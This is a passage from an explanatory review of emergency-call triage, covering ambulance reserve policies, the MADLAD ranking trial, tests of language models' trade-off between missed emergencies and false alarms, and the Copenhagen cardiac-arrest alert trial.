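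McLay and Mayorga analysed two ways of handling such doubt. As Park and Lee describe the model, calls have three apparent priorities, and the service either over-responds by treating the middle group as high-risk or under-responds by treating it as low-risk. McLay and Mayorga compared the best policy for each approach with a myopic one, which considers only the current call. Graves (2021) reports in *The Impact of Triage Classification Errors on Military Medical Evacuation System Performance* that the model's policies improved on the myopic one, but by less when classification errors were more common. That makes sense, because saving the nearest ambulance for somebody else only helps if the current patient can wait.

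Park and Lee compared missed emergencies with false alarms in a Seoul district that had six ambulances and about 128 calls a day, a quarter of them high-risk. Some of the ambulances had paramedics and advanced equipment, and the rest could give only basic care. Park and Lee varied the miss rate and the false-alarm rate from 0 to 40% and found that missed emergencies did more harm. Both errors did more harm when fewer of the ambulances were advanced. They concluded that services should treat patients as high-risk when in doubt.

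Their results only partly support that advice. They added a penalty equal to 30 minutes of delay whenever a high-risk patient waited more than seven minutes for proper care, and they gave a low-risk patient's minutes a quarter of the weight of a high-risk patient's. They also compared equal changes in the miss and false-alarm rates, but a real service usually has to accept a much larger rise in false alarms for a small fall in misses. And because their model sends every patient an ambulance immediately if one is free, they didn't test whether some callers should wait while the service keeps one in reserve.

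### Keeping an ambulance in reserve

*Optimal Planning of Tiered Emergency Medical Services* (Yoon, 2019) tested that option with five ambulances and data from Hanover County, Virginia. When the number of free ambulances falls to a set reserve, low-priority calls go to a neighbouring service. High-priority calls go there only if all five ambulances are busy.

Yoon's calculation assumes that every call has the right priority. The last column below is calculated as if one emergency in ten had been given a low priority.

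| Ambulances in reserve | High-priority calls passed on | Low-priority calls passed on | Emergencies passed on at a 10% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 19.4% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 41.2% | 4.4% |

With perfect sorting, each extra ambulance held in reserve helps emergencies. With a 10% miss rate, holding one in reserve still helps, but holding two is worse than holding none, because the callers the service turns away include missed emergencies. Once the miss rate exceeds about 18%, holding even one does more harm than good. Miss rates in Vaud, Tampere and Oslo were a little below that level, and the Western Cape's, at 46%, was far above it. A service therefore needs to know its miss rate before it decides to hold ambulances back.

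The best number of ambulances to hold in reserve also depends on how much value is placed on covering low-priority calls. Yoon found that it was three if covering a low-priority call was worth a tenth as much as covering a high-priority one, and none if it was worth half as much. Holding ambulances in reserve helped less when low-priority callers waited in a queue instead of going to another service, because the same five ambulances still had to reach them eventually.

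### Ranking the patients who are waiting

When several patients are waiting for one ambulance, a threshold is of little use, because all of them may be below it and the dispatcher still has to pick someone. ESO's *When Do Minutes Matter?* (2024), a white paper from a company that sells software to ambulance services, points out that most dispatch protocols grade urgency on the assumption that an ambulance can leave immediately and were not designed to rank people in a queue.

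A Swedish team has built software for this purpose. It predicts what will happen to each patient by combining many small decision trees trained on past calls, rather than by using a language model. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, tested an early version on 13,595 patients whom ambulances had taken to hospital in the Uppsala region in 2018. The table compares the area under the curve, the measure from the Quebec study, on which guessing scores 0.5.

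| Outcome | Nurse's priority | Software, using call data only |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Intensive care or death in hospital | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Death within two days | 0.66 | 0.79 |

They also calculated what would have happened if the software had set the priorities, with the same number of patients at each level. The share of patients who needed intensive care or died in hospital would have risen from 15% to 22% in the top priority and fallen from 4% to 1% in the lowest. Because the number of siren responses would have stayed the same, this would be a gain in accuracy, unlike the Quebec committee's extra caution.

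The software was worse than the nurses at identifying patients who needed treatment from the ambulance crew. Of the patients it would have given the lowest priority, 6.1% had travelled to hospital with lights and sirens, compared with 1.7% of those the nurses had given the lowest priority. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need an ambulance within minutes but hardly any hospital care afterwards. The score was trained to predict hospital outcomes, so it was unlikely to rank such a patient highly.

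### The MADLAD trial

For the randomised trial, the team changed what the software predicts. It gave the most weight to whether the crew would find something abnormal in the patient's airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness, followed by whether the patient would travel to hospital with lights and sirens. The software could also use the nurses' free-text notes. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*.

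The trial, known as MADLAD, ran from 2021 to 2024 in Uppsala and later in neighbouring Västmanland as well. It covered 1,245 shortages, in which at least two low-priority adults were waiting and one ambulance had become free. The dispatcher selected the patients on a computer, which marked the one with the highest risk score in a random subset of shortages. The dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and chose who would get the ambulance. The trial excluded life-threatening calls, for which the services usually keep an ambulance free.

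A choice counted as correct if the ambulance went to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which crews calculate from vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of shortages with the software and 62.5% without it, a difference of about one more correct choice in every 17 shortages. Random choice would have been correct in 55.7%, so the software nearly doubled the dispatchers' advantage over chance, from 6.8 to 12.6 percentage points.

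The evidence for this gain is weak. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63, so the data are compatible with almost no effect. The team also filled in missing vital signs using a method that relies on random numbers. Spangler and colleagues report that changing the starting point for those numbers can change whether the result is statistically significant.

The trial was also too small. The team stopped before reaching the planned 1,500 shortages because one of them had to include the study in a doctoral thesis. Even 1,500 would probably not have been enough. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, they needed about 1,370 shortages in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise they hoped for, from 65.3% to 70.3%.

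Some dispatchers may also have pressed the button again when they didn't get the software's advice. The final count was 660 shortages with advice and 585 without, although patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex.

NEWS has advantages as the outcome measure because the software was not trained to predict it and the crews who took the vital signs did not know which patients had been ranked. But someone having a stroke or in severe pain can have nearly normal vital signs and a low score. Crews also reached some patients later than others, so the later scores may reflect changes during the wait. The trial counted ties as correct. Above all, it did not measure whether anyone survived or recovered better because of the software.

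Even so, ranking avoids some of the difficulties of a threshold. The software only has to put patients in the right order, so its probabilities need not be accurate, and nobody has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed emergency. Ranking also adds no ambulance journeys. But it cannot show whether everyone in the queue could safely have stayed at home, or whether one of them should not have been made to wait at all.

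### Whether the limit should change with the workload

The calculations above give a service good reason to change its decision threshold during the day as the number of free crews changes. Sending an ambulance to a caller with a 5% chance of an emergency may make sense when eight crews are free but not when only one is. Software could adjust the threshold for every call, which would be impractical with a written protocol.

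The objection is that two callers with the same symptoms would get different responses because one rang on a Friday night, even though people can't choose when they have an emergency. Yoon notes that a policy that takes account of workload can send different types of ambulance to two identical patients. If some districts are short of ambulances most of the time, their residents would also consistently face a stricter test than everyone else. And the service would have less reason to hire more crews, because its rules would respond to a staffing shortage by classing fewer calls as urgent.

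A fixed threshold doesn't treat those two callers equally either. They would get the same priority code, but the one who rang on Friday night would still wait longer. Keeping the threshold fixed could lengthen that wait by putting more minor cases ahead of that caller. So fairness is a stronger argument against relaxing the limit on missed emergencies than against ever moving the threshold.

A service can reasonably keep the same limit on the miss rate at all hours and let the threshold vary as long as misses stay within that limit. It should raise the threshold only for callers who can get help elsewhere, such as from a nurse who is free to talk to them. If these callers would join the queue for the same ambulances, raising the threshold saves no crew time and makes any missed emergency wait longer. The threshold should not change for conditions such as cardiac arrest. A few published threshold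 levels, tied to the number of free ambulances, would also be easier to check than a threshold that shifts continuously, provided the software records which level applied to each call.

The service also has to measure its miss rate separately for ambulance shortages. Suppose 80% of emergencies arrive at normal times, when it misses 4%, and the other 20% arrive during shortages, when it misses 9%. Its overall miss rate is 5%, but that yearly average would not show that emergencies are more than twice as likely to be missed during shortages.

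## How language models trade the two errors, by default and under instruction

A language model that sorts patients makes some trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms, even if nobody has chosen a threshold for it. A service that uses one needs to know what that trade-off is and whether an instruction can change it. Few researchers have tested language models on emergency calls, so the most detailed evidence comes from chatbots that advise the public.

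### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and published the results in Nature Medicine as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs or blood results. They presented each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, for a total of 960 conversations. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, in whether they included a remark that might bias the judgement of urgency, and in whether they mentioned an obstacle to getting care.

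The chatbot ran on GPT-5-mini with reasoning, which means the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. It had to choose one of four urgency levels. Three doctors had decided which levels were correct, and the table covers only the half of the vignettes for which they accepted a single level.

| Correct answer | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
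| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health missed 33 of the 64 emergencies, but it also told most people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. Making it more cautious across the board would therefore have led it to send even more people to a doctor unnecessarily. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product.

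The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, each in 16 variants. The vignettes covered only two conditions: an asthma attack that had not fully responded to an inhaler, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. After a reviewer pointed out how few emergencies the test contained, Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, according to the published review file.

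| Emergencies missed | With measurements | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Including the textbook emergencies lowers the miss rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of the product's miss rate among real users, because both depend on which conditions the researchers included. The 16 variants are also not 16 independent tests, since most of the changes made little difference to the answers.

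The test does give good evidence of a particular weakness. The chatbot recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs but not an asthma attack that was still getting worse. It often justified this by saying that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Dispatchers in Oslo had similar difficulty with badly injured patients who were fully alert.

### Recovering a cost ratio from a model's answers

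A model could miss these patients because it does not recognise the danger, or because it recognises the danger and applies too high a threshold. Yamin and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, reused the vignettes to tell the two apart. Their method needs only the model's answers:

1. They ask the model for the probability that the patient needs emergency care now. The question does not mention costs or what will happen next.
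2. In a separate conversation, so that the first answer cannot influence the second, they give the model the same vignette and ask whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no.
3. They fit a curve to all the pairs of answers and find the probability at which the model switches from no to yes. The threshold formula, turned round, converts that probability p into a cost ratio of (1 − p) ÷ p.
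4. They repeat the second question with a cost ratio stated in the prompt, from 1:100 to 100:1, and check whether the switching point moves to where it should.

Suppose a model flags nearly every patient whose probability of having an emergency it estimates at above 20%, and almost no one else. It acts as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as a false alarm (0.8 ÷ 0.2). If the prompt then sets this ratio at 10, the threshold should drop to about 9%, and the model should now flag a patient with a 15% probability.

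The third step compares the model's decisions with its own probabilities, so it does not require knowing which patients had emergencies. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the probabilities are accurate. Yamin and colleagues checked that by comparing the probabilities with the doctors' answers.

The tests covered two models from each of three companies: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4. Each model ran at three reasoning settings, for 18 configurations. A single relative weighting of missed emergencies against false alarms usually explained 80% to 100% of a configuration's decisions.

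In the main analysis, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies in its published answers, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. When given no ratio for weighing missed emergencies against false alarms, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94–100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. All the models in that comparison, including GPT-5-mini, ranked these patients well, with an area under the curve between 0.95 and 0.99. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute most of the difference in performance to the models' thresholds.

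The trade-off made by the more cautious models gets worse as emergencies become rarer. In the least favourable pairing of those figures, a model catches 94% of emergencies at a 28% false-alarm rate. Among the vignettes, 11% of which were emergencies, it would raise about three more false alarms than ChatGPT Health for each extra emergency caught. On a phone line where 1% of callers have an emergency, it would raise about 39 more for each extra emergency caught.

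By default, all 18 configurations treated a miss as worse than a false alarm, but the recovered ratios varied widely between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. A centre that switches to a cheaper reasoning setting could therefore change how many emergencies its software misses, even if the prompt stays the same.

### Stating the ratio in the prompt

Most models responded when the prompt stated a cost ratio, although not all of them responded enough.

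| Configuration | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 at every reasoning setting; GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models with reasoning | followed it closely across most of the range |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 at every setting | moved in the right direction, but too little |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models with reasoning off or minimal | barely moved |

The two Claude models fell short most clearly at extreme ratios, including 100, which an ambulance service might well want for cardiac arrest. The service could compensate by stating a higher ratio than it wants, but it would have to test how much higher, and test again whenever the model changed.

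The configurations that barely changed remained strongly weighted toward avoiding misses, regardless of the prompt. If a service raised the stated threshold during an ambulance shortage, it would get just as many false alarms as before. The service couldn't tell from any single yes-or-no answer that the model had not followed the instruction.

Yamin and colleagues also tried stating the threshold, such as 0.09, instead of the ratio. The results were similar, so converting the ratio into a threshold is not the main difficulty.

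### Setting the threshold outside the model

A service can instead ask the model only for a probability and let ordinary software compare it with a threshold. The software applies the threshold exactly, even if the model doesn't follow instructions about how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms.

This arrangement also works better when the model is poorly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 30% probability, about 30% turn out to have emergencies. If a model doubles every risk and is told to use a ratio of 20, it answers yes from a stated probability of 5%. But a stated 5% means a real risk of 2.5%, so the model acts as if the ratio were 39. A centre that sets the threshold outside the model can test several values on calls that experts have reviewed. It would find that 10% works best, which gives the right decisions even though the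 model's probabilities are still wrong.

Models other than those Yamin and colleagues tested are also poorly calibrated. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, asked models to rate their confidence in their triage of real patients at a German emergency department. The models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 10 to 36 percentage points on average, and they were mostly overconfident. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when its answer was right and 76% when it was wrong. In their reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that this stated confidence is not useful for judging whether an answer is correct.

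One difficulty is that the right probability of an emergency depends on how common emergencies are in the group the message comes from. Emergencies made up 11% of the vignettes in Yamin and colleagues' main analysis and 51% in a broader one, and they might make up 1% of calls to a police force's non-emergency number. A single message gives a model too little information to determine which of these groups it came from.

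An external threshold requires the model to rank patients well and the link between its probabilities and real emergencies to stay stable. The probabilities must also be spread out, because no threshold can separate two patients who both get 0.05. Yamin and colleagues found that weaker models gave probabilities in a narrow range. The researchers suggest that a hospital could choose its threshold from a modest sample of reviewed cases. But on a line where 1% of calls are emergencies, finding even the 59 emergencies needed for a Neyman–Pearson guarantee would mean reviewing about 5,900 randomly chosen calls.

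The external threshold is the better default for a call centre because anyone can look up its value, and changing it does not alter how the model reads the call. Stating the ratio in the prompt makes more sense when the model has to choose among several responses, although Yamin and colleagues tested only a choice between two.

### How much of the shortfall a threshold explains

The case for blaming ChatGPT Health's threshold is weaker than the high ranking scores make it seem, because those scores rest on the same four emergency vignettes. A model that recognised asthma and ketoacidosis would score well even if it missed a subtle stroke.

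Yamin and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,248 responses, of which 640 counted as emergencies. The area under the curve was lower, between 0.88 and 0.94 for the four models they compared directly. This set covers 40 emergency vignettes instead of four, but it uses a looser definition of an emergency. The doctors were unanimous about only 12 of the 40, and for the other 28 they also accepted having the patient see a doctor within 24–48 hours.

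ChatGPT Health also missed more emergencies than a high threshold alone would explain. Applying a threshold to GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have caught more emergencies at the same false-alarm rate. When Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a ratio of 5 or 10, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies than ChatGPT Health without raising more false alarms, which moving a threshold cannot achieve. Yamin and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may not apply one consistent ratio. They could not check this because OpenAI has not published its instructions to the model and the tested version is no longer available.

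Another possible cause is the form of the question. ChatGPT Health chose among four levels, while the models in the reanalysis answered yes or no. That format left out the option of seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, which ChatGPT Health usually recommended for the asthma attack.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, showed how much such details matter. They gave the 60 vignettes to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The next table shows how often they missed the same four emergencies.

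| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | one of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | one of four letters | 21% |

Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also sorted the free-text answers into the four levels, and every miss was an answer they had classed as "within 24–48 hours". The advice in those answers was usually more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis, the typical advice was to test for ketones immediately, see a doctor the same day, and go to the emergency department if the result was high. Across all the vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers made the next step depend on information the model did not have.

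That is reasonable advice from a chatbot, which can wait for a reply. A dispatch system must eventually choose one response, so a forced choice is closer to its task, provided it can ask its questions first.

The correct answer to the asthma vignettes is open to dispute. A doctor who checked the results for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that the patient needed an emergency department immediately. If that doctor is right, most of ChatGPT Health's published misses should not count as misses.

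### Looking for urgency inside the model

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for where a model's answer goes wrong, using three small models whose internal workings researchers can inspect: Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a vignette called for emergency care.

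The probe separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly while the models were processing the description, with an area under the curve of 0.95 to 1.00. Just before the models chose a letter, the area was 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for Qwen3-8B, where guessing would give 0.5. Most of the activity at that point was related to the multiple-choice instructions.

This suggests that a model can represent urgency internally and still give the wrong answer, but does not prove it, because the model may not use the information that a probe can read. Qwen3-8B still picked an acceptable level for 75% of the vignettes, so some information about urgency must have reached its answer in a form the probe missed. When the researchers altered the relevant activity in Gemma 3 4B, at most two of its 60 answers changed. A fault near the point of answering also may not be a badly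 placed threshold, so telling the model how much worse one error is than the other may not correct it.

### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

ChatGPT Health's miss rate is far from typical of language models. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes, a quarter of which were emergencies. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro; Grok-3 and Grok-4; and DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2512 and Qwen3-235B.

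The chatbots made 763 over-triage errors and 23 under-triage errors. All 23 were emergencies for which a chatbot recommended assessment within 24–48 hours instead of immediately. These were 5.5% of the 415 emergency trials (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). The interval is wide because those trials reused just 28 vignettes.

The raw counts overstate the chatbots' tendency to raise false alarms. Most of the 763 errors were only one level too high, such as advising an assessment within a week when routine care would do. The equivalent of a false alarm in dispatch is recommending immediate assessment for someone who does not need it. The chatbots caught 94.5% of emergencies, and the published rates imply that they raised this kind of false alarm in about 16–19% of the non-emergency trials. Those results are close to what Yamin and colleagues found for general models with no stated ratio.

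Thresholds explain much of the difference between these chatbots. The chatbots ranked the vignettes in a similar order, and those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a correction for each chatbot, which replaced some of the triage levels it assigned with others, and applied it to new messages about the same patients. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. Whether the corrections would work for new patients is unknown.

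In the emergencies they missed, the chatbots often identified that a patient was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe, but did not treat this as an emergency because the patient had no active suicidal intent or was not violent. As with asthma, they seemed to require an unmistakable sign. They also rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases, so a service could not have used low confidence to pass those patients to a human.

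Newer models were not reliably better. In four comparisons of an older and a newer model from the same family, the share of emergencies caught rose by seven percentage points in one, rose by four in another, stayed the same in the third and fell by almost four in the fourth.

### Tests on real patients

There is little evidence from ambulance requests. *Use of a large language model (LLM) for ambulance dispatch and triage* (Shekhar, Kimbrell and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o mini on 392 real requests from a large US city. The model received the requests in groups of four and chose which patient should go first. Its choice matched that of a panel of experienced paramedics in 75 of 98 groups, compared with about 25 for random guessing. It agreed with the panel in 45 of the 48 groups where the paramedics were unanimous and in 30 of the 50 where they were not.

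This is the ranking task from the MADLAD trial, so it gives no miss rate. The panel's vote is also an opinion based on the same request, and nobody checked it against what the crews found. The later test of GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on call transcripts used much newer models, but it also graded how critical the cases were instead of following up the patients.

Two larger studies used emergency-department records. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The models were GPT-5 in its Thinking and Instant modes, Gemini 2.5, Qwen 3, Grok 4.0, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

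The study compared the models' ratings with those of the hospital's doctors on a five-level urgency scale. It measured agreement using weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 Instant to 0.47 for DeepSeek. All the models tended to rate patients as more urgent than the doctors did.

The models also predicted whether each patient would be admitted to hospital, and there they erred in different directions.

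| Model | Admitted patients identified | Other patients wrongly predicted to be admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 75% | about 24% |
| Qwen 3 | about 79% | about 43% |
| GPT-5 Instant | under 25% | about 15% |

Qwen 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 might differ mainly in their thresholds. GPT-5 Instant did barely better than chance, since admitting a random 15% of patients would identify 15% of those who needed admission. No cost ratio could make up for ranking patients so poorly. The finding that all capable models rank patients well may therefore hold for tidy vignettes but not for hospital records. However, GPT-5 Instant is also an older model and answered without extended reasoning, which could explain its poor result.

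The prompt may have made the problem worse. It asked for an urgency level, a clinic in Greek capital letters and an admission prediction, all in a format suitable for Excel. Depending on the model, between 2% and 10% of the answers were unusable, and Nedos and colleagues excluded them. A live service has to handle every call, so it would need a rule for unusable answers, such as passing the call to a person immediately.

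In Germany, Benning and colleagues compared 16 models with triage nurses on 16,107 adults who had walked into an emergency department. Agreement with the nurses, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. It reached the top of that range only with a prompt that led the model through the triage scale step by step, and prompt structure seemed to matter more than model size. In a reproducibility test, the answers varied substantially in 23% of cases, so someone who called twice with the same complaint might get two different priorities.

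Step-by-step rules also helped in telephone triage. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a system in which the language model picks a nursing guideline and answers its questions, and the guideline determines the level of care. On one set of intake notes, models that chose the level themselves had over-triage rates of up to 50%, while the guideline system's rate was at most 2% and its under-triage stayed low. Most of the team work for Vstorm, the Polish company that developed the system. Such a system will also miss the emergencies that its guideline misses, for example if the guideline gives a low priority to an unusual heart attack.

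Both hospital studies used staff decisions as the reference standard, so a model that spotted an emergency the nurse had missed would be marked wrong. High agreement would show that the model can imitate the staff, but a service that wants to miss fewer emergencies needs to compare the model's and the staff's decisions with what later happened to the patients.

### What written cases leave out

In most of these tests, the model gets a finished description in which somebody has already worked out which details matter. The psychiatric messages, for example, had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the right answer. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that even the "limited information" in some emergency-department tests came from notes written by doctors, whereas patients do not know which details are important.

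Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that models probably do no better on messy real messages than on clean vignettes, so the measured error rates are a minimum. That is plausible but not certain. ChatGPT Health missed five of the 16 ketoacidosis cases with blood results and none of those without, so extra information can sometimes lead a model to underestimate an emergency. Real patients can also answer questions, which the test did not allow.

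Messages from real patients do seem harder to triage. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested six smaller or older models on 300 questions people sent to an online doctor service. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, scoring 0.475 on a scale where 1 means every message was sorted into the correct one of four levels. Only 26 of the messages were emergencies, too few to measure a miss rate with any precision.

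**Distressed callers.** *DispatchMAS*, a paper on AI agents for emergency medical services, lists distress, ambiguous descriptions and language differences among the reasons emergency calls are hard to sort. A caller may shout, repeat the address or play the problem down. In the ChatGPT Health test, adding a remark that could bias the judgement of urgency made answers to borderline cases shift more often, in 13% of cases instead of 3%. About half of those shifts were towards less urgent care. A caller who says "he's probably just tired" may have the same effect on a model that listens to the call.

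One study, *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), did use calls from people in distress. It compared two models, one trained on the Arabic text of the calls and one on a machine translation into English. The English model found 16 of 18 high-risk calls and raised six false alarms among 42 others, while the Arabic model found 12 and raised three. With so few high-risk calls, chance could explain the difference. The English model may also just have flagged calls more readily, so these results don't show that translation improves triage.

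Typed vignettes contain no misheard words, so they cannot reveal transcription errors, however many a supplier uses. On a live call, speech recognition can mishear words because of a poor line, a strong accent or several people talking at once. If it drops the "not" from "not breathing", it reverses the meaning of the most important sentence in the call, and even a model that triages the transcript correctly is working from the wrong facts about the patient. A centre can measure the effect of these errors by running the same recorded calls through the model twice, once with the automatic transcript and once with a transcript that a person has corrected.

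**Questions never asked.** When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let models answer freely, 37% of the answers contained at least one question to the patient. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that training teaches models to continue the text in front of them, not to notice what is missing from it, which is too pessimistic as a general claim. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues ended each conversation after the model's answer, so their study does not show whether the models asked the most useful question or would have changed their advice after hearing the reply. They recommend conversations with patient replies written in advance. Verily's simulated patients, who gave details only when asked, were a step in that direction.

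This gap is more serious on emergency calls because the caller may never volunteer the decisive fact. In about one in five of the English cardiac arrests, nobody described the patient as unconscious with abnormal breathing at any point in the call. Suppose a model catches 95% of emergencies when it has a complete description, but the decisive fact never comes up in 10% of emergencies and the transcript garbles it in another 5%. If the model misses all of those patients, its sensitivity on live calls falls to about 81%.

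## What happens when dispatchers can ignore the model's advice

If a dispatcher makes the final decision, a model's own error rates don't show how many emergencies the service will miss. The dispatcher may catch an emergency that the model missed, or overrule the model when it was right. For the two together, the formula is:

sensitivity of the pair = (s × a) + ((1 − s) × b)

Suppose a model flags 90% of emergencies, and dispatchers respond urgently to 85% of those and catch 40% of the unflagged ones unaided. Together, they catch 80.5% of emergencies, less than the 90% the model would catch alone. If dispatchers acted on every flag and still caught 40% of the unflagged emergencies, the total would be 94%.

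Multiplying the model's miss rate by the dispatchers' gives the combined miss rate only if dispatchers act on every call the model flags and the two make unrelated mistakes. Under those conditions, a model that misses 10% of emergencies and dispatchers who miss 20% would together miss only 2%. But a caller who describes a dying patient's gasps as breathing may mislead both the model and the dispatcher.

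The danger also depends on which way the advice pushes.

| | Advice to send more help | Advice to send less help |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher follows wrong advice | false alarm | missed emergency |
| Dispatcher ignores correct advice | missed emergency | false alarm |

Copenhagen has run a randomised trial of model advice to send more help. Seattle uses model advice to send less help, and has published no error rates for it.

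### The Copenhagen trial

From September 2018 to December 2019, Copenhagen's emergency medical service ran software that analysed calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues reported the results in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). The software was an older speech classifier, not a large language model. Every second, it estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. Once the probability passed a preset threshold, it could show the dispatcher an on-screen alert.

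The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert, but if they followed it, they had to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately. The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| False discovery rate | 82.2% | 44.2% |

The trial randomised only calls that the software had flagged. Dispatchers saw the alert for about half of these calls, and for the rest the software recorded it without showing it. Blomberg and colleagues then excluded the false alerts and some other calls, such as repeat calls about the same patient and those where someone had already started CPR, leaving 654 cardiac arrests.

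Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .15). With this many patients, the true effect could be between a loss of about 1.6 percentage points and a gain of 6.8. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, so the alerts did not save time.

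The alerts could help only a little because the software mostly flagged arrests that dispatchers would have recognised anyway. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests without seeing an alert, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. The team had planned the trial around a 10-point improvement, which is impossible from a baseline of 90.5%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 90.5% to 93.1% would need about 1,740 arrests in each group, which would take about seven years at Copenhagen's pace.

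The 93.1% also leaves out the arrests that the software missed, so it is not the sensitivity of software and dispatchers together. The published figures allow a rough estimate of that sensitivity. If dispatchers recognised 90.5% of all flagged arrests without help, they must have recognised only about 4% of the unflagged ones to reach 77.5% overall. The formula then gives the pair a sensitivity of about 80% with alerts, well below the software's 85%. The estimate is uncertain because the reviewers listened only to arrests that the software had flagged, so the 77.5% must rest partly on some other measure of recognition.

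The 85% covers only the calls that the software analysed. A quarter of the calls went unanalysed because the servers were too small for the workload. If arrests were as common in those calls as in the rest, the software flagged about 64% of all arrests during the trial.

### The price of heeding every alert

Of the 654 cardiac arrests, dispatchers missed 54 that the software had flagged, including 22 where the alert was on screen. Acting on every alert would have caught all 54, but it would also have meant a full cardiac arrest response for 1,519 more people who were not in cardiac arrest, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. By the threshold rule, acting on every alert is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than about 28 times as bad as an unnecessary full response.

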